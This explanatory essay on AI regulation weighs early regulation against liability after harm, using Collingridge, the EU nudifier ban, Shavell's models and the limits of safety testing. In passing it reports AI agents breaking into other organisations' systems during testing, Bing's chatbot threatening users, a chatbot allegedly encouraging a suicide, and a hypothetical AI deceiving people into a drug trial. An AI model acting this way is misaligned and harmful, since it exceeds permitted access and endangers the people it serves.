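Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In Croy's (1996) retelling, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. A British Royal Commission had tried to identify the risks two years earlier. Its main worry, according to Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI*, was the dust that cars threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

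Cars became entrenched in several ways. Carmakers built factories that were of little use for anything else, and governments built roads. That money could not be recovered even if cars turned out to be a bad idea, so it made sense to keep using the factories and roads. People moved to houses too far from work to walk, and shops moved to where drivers could park. Driving became a habit even for short trips. Carmakers, oil companies and motorists' clubs gained a reason to oppose restrictions, and the money and members to do it effectively. By then, a government that wanted fewer cars would also have needed to provide buses and rearrange towns.

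Experts can become entrenched too. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling recall that findings by Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Errors take longer to find when one scientist dominates a field. Competition can also narrow the choice of designs, because firms improve the established one instead of trying another.

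Still, regulators did eventually make cars much cleaner. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, looks back over four decades and rejects the idea that control always comes too late. Regulators have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. They can understand the gases a new engine emits even though the engine itself may be hard to understand. They have also done well with civil aviation, where a fairly small number of competent organisations run standardised equipment with several layers of protection.

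According to the article, a technology is harder to control when its risk depends on how people respond to it, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Both are true of a general-purpose AI model. The article also warns that letting regulation catch up works only if the technology does no sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

### What Collingridge recommended

If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, an early regulator does not know what to restrict. A regulator of cars in 1906, for example, might have written rules about dust. This weakens the common argument that the dilemma justifies regulating early. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work.

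Collingridge thought that mistakes were inevitable and that people should therefore make decisions that are easy to correct. He meant decisions where mistakes are quick and cheap to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. He favoured keeping several options open, choosing many small units over a few large ones, and avoiding high fixed costs. A hospital following this advice with a sepsis model might sign a one-year contract, keep its staff practised in the old procedure, and count the missed cases every month.

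This remedy is attractive because it seems not to require foresight. An engineer can work out how long it would take to switch a system off without knowing what will go wrong with it. Collingridge also listed warning signs visible in advance, including long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

Croy objects that the remedy still relies on prediction. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908, a carmaker could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. Croy proposes making at least some of the options under development easy to correct, rather than all of them. He also points out that ignorance is rarely total. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those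 of the motor car in 1908.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail against powerful companies. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which require large changes quickly.

### Three choices in numbers

An invented example shows when reversibility is worth paying for. A city is considering an AI system that has a 30% chance of causing serious harm. It has three choices, with costs in millions of euros:

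- Restrict the system now, which prevents the harm but costs 25 in lost benefits.
- Wait, which costs nothing unless the harm occurs. If it does, the city suffers 40 in harm and pays 60 to replace a system on which everyone relies.
- Pay 5 now to keep the system reversible, for instance by maintaining the old procedure alongside it. The harm would still cost 40, but correction would cost only 10.

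The expected cost of each option is what the city is certain to pay, plus the probability of harm times the combined cost of the harm and its correction. Restriction costs 25. Waiting costs 0.3 × 100 = 30. Keeping the system reversible costs 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 20, so it has the lowest expected cost.

| Probability of harm | Restrict now | Wait | Keep reversible | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 5 | 7.5 | Wait |
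| 10% | 25 | 10 | 10 | Wait or keep reversible |
| 30% | 25 | 30 | 20 | Keep reversible |
| 40% | 25 | 40 | 25 | Restrict or keep reversible |
| 60% | 25 | 60 | 35 | Restrict |

Waiting is cheapest when the chance of harm is below 10%, reversibility between 10% and 40%, and restriction above 40%. This partly answers Croy. The city does need to estimate the chance of harm, but a rough estimate is enough because every probability between 10% and 40% leads to the same choice. It also needs to know how much reversibility costs. At a 30% chance of harm, restriction becomes cheaper than reversibility if keeping the system reversible costs more than 10 up front.

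The results depend on the assumptions that the restriction targets the right harm and that the harm is moderate. If there is only an even chance that the restriction targets the right harm, the expected cost of restricting at a 30% probability rises to 25 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, making it the worst choice. If the harm costs 200 instead of 40, reversibility is never the cheapest choice, because it makes the system easier to replace but does nothing for the people already hurt. The city should then wait if the probability is below about 10% and restrict if it is higher.

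### Whether the dilemma applies to AI

People foresaw some effects of AI well. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives the example of biased decisions. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities, and proposed ways to reduce the problem. Lazar believes this is why the harm has been smaller than their work might have led people to fear. That is plausible but hard to verify, since nobody knows how much discrimination would have occurred without the warnings. The current amount is probably unknown too, given the unpublished hiring audits in New York.

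Other forecasts failed. Lazar mentions predictions that AI-generated content would single-handedly destroy democratic institutions, and that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets. In his view, forecasters go wrong when they try to deduce a technology's overall effect on society from the technology alone. He suggests that they stay within a "technological horizon", the range of situations that people can reasonably understand from present AI systems and institutions, and ask which features of a system make particular harms more likely. For example, a forecaster could have said that a hiring tool trained on past hiring decisions might copy their bias, even though they could not have said how many people would use it.

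Lazar suspects that even AI capable of transforming every part of society falls within this horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. He acknowledges that experts disagree. The more a system's abilities differ from those of today's models, the less information there is for his method to use.

AI can also spread quickly, which leaves little time to learn from early use. The research behind Google's search engine took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, according to Lazar, a new method for predicting clicks could go from a research conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. Companies can now add a new model to software that people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists whom Lazar cites, argue that new research often takes a long time to become useful products. Both views can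 be right about different uses of AI, since a company can update a chatbot without anyone else's cooperation, while a hospital has to train its staff to use a new tool.

Easy updates also make mistakes easier to correct. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user overnight, whereas a carmaker in 1950 could not do this with cars it had already sold. But users still depend on the systems they have adopted. Many hospitals, for example, kept using Epic's first sepsis model long after the second came out.

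Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is much harder to undo. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one. A check before publication is therefore the developer's last chance to keep the model out of circulation.

### Nudifiers, from first use to ban

Nudifiers turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. They are a useful test of the dilemma because their harm was never hard to foresee. They first became popular in 2017, according to Euronews' *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026), and early cases in schools followed around 2023. In late 2025, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* called the tools "as entrenched as ever". The main site of one nudifier, Clothoff, received 1.98 million visits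 in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier that year.

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, its list of prohibited practices did not include nudifiers. European law dealt with the images they produce only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who co-led work on the 2026 amendment, as saying that people perceived a gap in the law.

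The problem drew wide attention in late December 2025, when the mainstream chatbot Grok gained the ability to edit pictures and users flooded the social network X with sexualised images of women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that investigations of X began almost immediately. EU negotiators agreed on a ban in May 2026. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026), and it took effect on 2 December.

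The ban came roughly nine years after the tools became popular, but less than a year after the Grok images. Ignorance of the harm cannot explain the delay, because nudifiers are designed to produce harmful images. Legislators had the knowledge that Collingridge thought they would lack, but they acted only after a scandal.

By the time they did, the tools were widely used. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies online harm, counted 181 websites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. More than half of the traffic to the ten largest came from people who went straight to the site, and only a quarter came from unpaid search results. Removing these ten sites from search engines would therefore leave most of their traffic unaffected.

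Nine of the ten leading AI "nudification" sites were still online the day the EU's ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The one site that seemed to have disappeared operated under Estonian law. One day is too short to judge enforcement. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools, and providers that break the ban face the AI Act's highest fines.

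Nudifiers are entrenched in a different way from the motor car. They are hard to eliminate because they are easy to copy and to reach from another country, even though no town depends on them and closing them all would disrupt no legitimate business. The models behind them may also remain available after a website closes. The Next Web reports on an investigation of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and small applications. The platform already banned sexual images made without consent, but only 3% of the applications that the investigators audited moderated their own output.

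The European Union's ban includes a duty to act before release. It covers systems intended to make such images, and also general image tools if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider can test for this before release by trying to undress photographs of consenting adults. Such a test might well have exposed the problem with Grok. It would not have stopped Clothoff, because a company whose product is meant to make such images has no reason to submit it for inspection. Providers who publish their models must also correct reported misuse, but only by measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, and these measures cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

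### Whether to wait for evidence

The same question of timing divides people who argue about "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for advanced AI models, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Bommasani and 16 colleagues asked for strong evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". One reason for such caution is that early restrictions can backfire. Chesterman writes that when the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, its researchers fell behind those in other countries.

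In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that waiting does not reliably produce the evidence. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A good record can mislead too, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

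Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they must go about it. A ban on a use of AI is substantive regulation. Process regulation includes requiring developers to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules generate the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, and by their count the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the UK had adopted one.

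Requiring incident reports is close to Collingridge's remedy, since the reports help people discover mistakes sooner. It also narrows the dispute, because Bommasani and colleagues objected to highly committal policies, and a duty to report incidents hardly commits a government to anything. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose, which is a good reason to read the article carefully but does not refute it.

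Process rules also have weaknesses. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible, but they do not measure it, which is the only way to know how much of a burden checks impose. Reports are useless if nobody acts on them. Governments had years of evidence about nudifiers, for example, and still did not ban them.

The hardest case is a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help someone build a weapon. A reporting duty would reveal the harm only after copies had spread, so a government that wants to prevent it has to restrict publication before it has evidence of harm. In the city's example with a harm of 200, restricting early was the right choice if the probability of harm was above about 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability for the most extreme risks, because there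 is no past data to calibrate it. If they are right, legislators cannot rely on this calculation and have to decide whether they would rather risk blocking a useful, harmless model or allowing the permanent release of a dangerous one.

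## Prior checks compared with liability after harm

A government that cannot predict what a new AI system will do could let the company decide whether to release it and make the company pay for any harm. This approach would rely mainly on tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them or damage their property. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have.

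### The case for making companies pay

The argument for relying on liability starts from the fact that a developer earns the profits from a powerful model while other people bear much of the risk. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without being told which ones. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) contrasts this with an agency that writes safety rules. The agency knows less about the model than the developer does, so some of its rules will be too strict and others too lax.

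Weil adds that a company can satisfy a rule and stop there, whereas strict liability rewards it for finding better precautions. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A jury also has an advantage over a regulator because it decides after a system has failed and can learn from how it failed.

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) took a similar view in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They wanted liability to be the main form of regulation, carefully divided between developers and deployers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that even sophisticated checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real use. Liability can also deal with these harms, because courts consider them after they occur.

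### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, worked out when this argument holds. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or the authority
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do
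- whether its victims would sue
- how much each approach costs to administer

Liability works well when someone chops down a tree in their garden, because they know far more than any official about the danger to the neighbour's garage, they can probably pay for the damage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. It works badly for a dam, whose collapse could cost more than the owner has, and for asbestos, where a patient may not be able to prove what caused the cancer. Liability is usually cheaper to administer than prior checks, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everyone.

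### The model, with numbers

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three conditions into equations. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The ideal level of care minimises the total cost to society, which is

x + p(x)h

A company that faces only liability minimises its own expected cost instead:

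x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that the victims sue and y is the company's assets. Damages are limited to min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A regulator can order a level of care whatever the company's assets. But it does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average harm.

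Suppose that a company spending x million euros on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 1/(1 + x). A company that spends nothing is certain to have an accident, and one that spends 4 million has a one-in-five chance. An accident would do 36 million euros of harm at half the companies and 164 million at the other half. More spending on care is worthwhile until the last euro prevents one euro of expected harm, which happens when x = √h − 1, where h is the harm in millions of euros. The ideal spending is therefore 5 million euros for the less dangerous companies and about 11.8 million for the more dangerous ones.

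The average harm is 100, so the regulator sets the standard at √100 − 1 = 9. This requires too much care from half the companies and too little from the rest, but the average cost to society is only 19.0, compared with 17.8 at the ideal.

Suppose liability replaces the standard, victims sue half the time, and each company has assets of 32. Every company then expects to pay 0.5 × 32 = 16 if it has an accident, so it spends √16 − 1 = 3. The dangerous companies have a one-in-four chance of causing harm of 164, and the average cost rises to 28.

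| Rule | Care if harm is 36 | Care if harm is 164 | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 | 11.8 | 17.8 |
| One standard for all | 9 | 9 | 19.0 |
| Liability, q = 0.5, assets of 32 | 3 | 3 | 28.0 |
| Liability, q = 0.5, ample assets | 3.2 | 8.1 | 18.9 |
| The same liability plus a standard of 5 | 5 | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Liability, q = 1, ample assets | 5 | 11.8 | 17.8 |

Liability works better than prior checks if victims always sue and companies can always pay. Each company is then liable for all the harm it might do, so it chooses the ideal level of care. The regulator cannot match this because it cannot tell the companies apart.

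Combining prior checks with liability works best between these extremes. When companies have ample assets but victims sue only half the time, a standard of 5 makes the less dangerous companies more careful, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous ones to exceed it. The regulator can therefore set the standard below the 9 it would need without liability. When companies have assets of only 32, adding liability to the standard of 9 changes nothing, because lawsuits alone would lead them to spend only 3.

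Modest differences in conditions can change whether liability or a uniform standard works better. In Shavell's example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability works better when they have assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, but worse when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

The basic model also assumes that companies know exactly how dangerous they are. Shavell then drops this assumption and lets the regulator know something about the risk that the companies do not. If the companies badly underestimate the danger, regulation works better than liability.

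Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to use both prior checks and liability, which applies even to companies that can pay damages and are always sued. Under negligence, a company has to guess how much care a court will later require. It may take too little care, hoping the court will be lenient, or too much, because a little extra could save it from paying anything. A minimum standard can correct some of these mistakes. Kolstad and colleagues expected the guessing to be hardest with new technologies, and gave genetic engineering as an example. Courts have only begun to hear cases about general-purpose AI models, so developers of these models now face the same difficulty.

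### What developers know

The first condition seems to favour liability for AI. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an enormous gap in knowledge between the leading developers and everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic experts. Users can also know things that a regulator does not. The hospitals in Michigan and Georgia needed very different alert settings for the same sepsis model, so a single national setting would have suited at most one of them.

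But a company's expertise reduces harm only if the company looks for risks, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages this. A company that skips a test has less evidence to hand over in a lawsuit. Test results that reveal a danger can help a victim prove what caused an injury. They also show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages, extra sums meant to punish the defendant.

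Testing can help a defendant too. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI, alleging that a chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough testing. Liability can therefore encourage testing as well as discourage it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The question would matter less if testing were a legal duty, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

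Developers may also be wrong about their own systems. In the 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model developers who disagree about how risky AI is. Taxing developers for the harm does not produce the best outcome, partly because the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. In their model, it works better for the regulator to decide whether a system needs a trial, then use the results to allow or refuse release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) had found that neither compulsory testing nor official approval was enough by itself. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal if tests were cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. These results come from models of simplified companies, but they agree with Shavell's on the value of using both prior checks and liability.

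Liability is cheaper to administer than prior checks for the many AI systems that rarely hurt anyone. Inspecting every spam filter, for example, would take a lot of work and prevent little harm. But when lawsuits do happen, they are slow and expensive. Tesla's appeal over the Key Largo crash was still pending more than seven years after the accident.

### Harms that nobody sues over

Suppose a biased CV-sifting system costs 10,000 applicants an average of €300 each in lost earnings. The total harm is €3 million, but few applicants would hire a lawyer to recover €300, and most will never learn why they were rejected. A group lawsuit can combine small claims once somebody has discovered the pattern. Other harms stay hidden for years. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites this delay among scholars' reasons for preferring regulation to lawsuits.

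Victims who sue for negligence must prove both that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused their injury. If a developer skipped a safety test and its chatbot then gave a patient dangerous medical advice, the patient must show that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model.

Publishing a model's weights can make the cause even harder to trace. In Ramakrishnan's example, criminals use a downloaded model in a cyberattack, and the victims cannot show which model it was. If the developer had kept the model on its own computers, the victims might have been able to identify it from the developer's logs. Liability can therefore reward a developer for choosing the more dangerous way to release a model.

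The condition is easier to meet when one person suffers a serious injury and a transcript records what the chatbot wrote. Several families have already sued over suicides. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to kill himself, without further proof of what the company did wrong. That would make such lawsuits more likely to succeed, but it would not help the 10,000 applicants.

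### Losses beyond any company's assets

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples involves a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

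Moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs another $40 million and cuts the expected harm by 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion, which makes it an excellent investment for society. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the change saves it just 0.5% of that, or $25 million. Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would stop at the basic programme. Under negligence, it has a better reason to continue, because a jury might decide that a developer with the comprehensive programme had been careful and owed nothing.

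In Noema, Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail to deter the largest harms. A developer whose AI system killed a million people would go bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher. Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk had an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

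Punitive damages for smaller accidents would give developers a reason to reduce the risk of harms they could never pay for. Weil acknowledges that this works only if smaller accidents tend to come before catastrophes. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Regulators have to estimate such probabilities too, as Weil points out, and they have to do it earlier.

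Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes insurance as the way liability works in practice. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy its model. The requirement would therefore act as a check before deployment, with the insurer as assessor. Weil, a leading advocate of liability, calls this "a bit of a hybrid" and would not rely on lawsuits alone for the worst risks.

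*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a fixed limit, as nuclear operators are. The limit would keep insurance affordable and might weaken deterrence only slightly, because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Weil rejects the comparison, arguing that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe and can therefore control the risk of harm beyond the limit, but nobody can yet write equivalent rules for very capable AI.

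### What money cannot repair

Shavell's model treats harm as a sum of money. This can work for deterrence, since the prospect of a large award may make a company careful even though the award cannot bring back the dead. It does not work for compensation. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could receive money years later, but it could not undo the years they had spent in debt.

For some harms, nobody has a realistic legal claim. Weil's examples include election interference and the effects of competition. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and another company then rushes out a dangerous product, the victims cannot plausibly sue the first company. Higher damages would not change this, so Weil accepts that publishing models may need direct regulation.

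There is also a moral objection to waiting for harm. A doctor who gives a patient an untested drug without her consent has wronged her, even if she recovers and the doctor offers to pay for any injury. Releasing an AI system with unknown effects can wrong the public in the same way. The pedestrian who died in Tempe had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil writes that most of the risk from advanced AI falls on third parties who have no choice about it.

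Taken strictly, this objection would rule out almost every new technology. No carmaker can ask every pedestrian for permission, and an official's approval is not the pedestrian's consent. The objection is more persuasive as a reason to learn as much as possible before exposing people who have not agreed. Developers can start with volunteers, and Article 61 of the AI Act requires informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of high-risk systems. Developers can also run a system silently, as the Tufts hospitals did with the sepsis model, so that its mistakes affect nobody.

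Tests can themselves harm outsiders. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the European Commission is looking into incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during testing. A check at release comes too late to prevent this. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament believe the law does not fully protect people and businesses when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

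### How the law combines them

Many industries already face both kinds of control. A drug company must test a new medicine before US regulators will approve it, and patients can still sue if it injures them. But the US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device could block lawsuits over its safety. It reached the opposite conclusion for drugs in 2009.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, explain when regulatory approval should protect a firm from lawsuits. Courts make mistakes, and fear of a wrong verdict can keep useful products off the market. A regulator can reduce that fear by identifying safe products in advance. But approval should only reduce damages, not remove them, unless the product would benefit society even when its maker was careless. A developer asking for immunity in exchange for passing a safety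 check would have to meet that demanding condition.

The European Union has not given AI companies this immunity. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law. The directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of negligence, and a product that meets every safety rule can still be defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

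The directive makes it easier for claimants to win. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. When a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, it can be enough to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

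Safety rules that apply before release also help people who sue afterwards. For example, a patient could cite a provider's breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirements to support a claim for compensation. Because those requirements have been postponed, claimants will have to rely on other safety laws, such as those on medical devices, until December 2027 at the earliest.

In Shavell's terms, the directive raises q, the chance of a successful lawsuit, but does not increase y, the company's assets. Governments may set up funds for victims of insolvent companies but do not have to. The directive compensates people only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, so neither a rejected job applicant nor a hacked company can use it. A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, which may exclude models that cause harm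 during testing. Nor is it liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because its faults often surprise its developers.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people sue when someone's fault in developing or using AI had harmed them, including through discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group who led Parliament's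 work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

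## How much a test before deployment can show

A duty to test protects people only if the tests can reveal the failures that matter. Frequent failures are easy to find, but one that happens once in 100,000 uses will probably not appear in a few thousand tests. If people use the system a million times a day, that failure would happen about ten times a day.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers try it n times. The chance that one answer is safe is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no dangerous answers still need to know how large p could be. By convention, they look for the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

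(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

If a chatbot passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Showing that the number is probably below one a day would take 3 million tests without a failure. A computer can generate the questions, but someone has to judge the answers. At a minute per answer, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. A second AI model could judge them faster, but it would overlook some dangerous answers.

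*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, warns that the rule can make side effects not seen in trials look more common than they are.

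A chatbot can also pass by luck. If 100 companies each submitted a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 uses, about five of the chatbots would pass all 3,000 tests. A company that fixes each failure and repeats the same tests until the chatbot passes them all cannot use the rule, because it has fitted the chatbot to those tests.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

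That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and many more miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
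| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before selling a self-driving car, developers cannot prove by test driving alone that it will cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Everyone who builds a car takes precautions, so the driving adds to evidence that already exists. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a chatbot fails once in 1,000 uses and a 90% chance that it fails once in 10,000. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance of the higher failure rate falls to 0.7%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be 6%. Earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but only if it is good, and the post accepts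 that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in a taxi service covering parts of five US metropolitan areas. At more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million within days. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, excluding freeways. By that comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and 82% fewer that injured anyone.

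The evidence on injuries is strong because the difference is large and Waymo's cars have driven far enough to measure it, but the evidence on deaths is still weak. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely meet the 95% standard. Driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years at the current pace.

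The mileage also combines every version of the software. A new version might brake differently, and it starts with no miles of its own. All the miles were driven in areas that don't get much snow. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. They also include old cars, but an insurance study that Waymo cites compared Waymo with recent models and still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

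Engineers could learn some of this before the service began. In a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But engineers cannot tell from past crashes how often new kinds will occur, or how other people will drive around a car with nobody at the wheel. They could learn only once the service was running that injury crashes at intersections would fall by 96% and rear-end injury crashes by 48%.

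### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

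Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. In one, testers remove bugs one at a time, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

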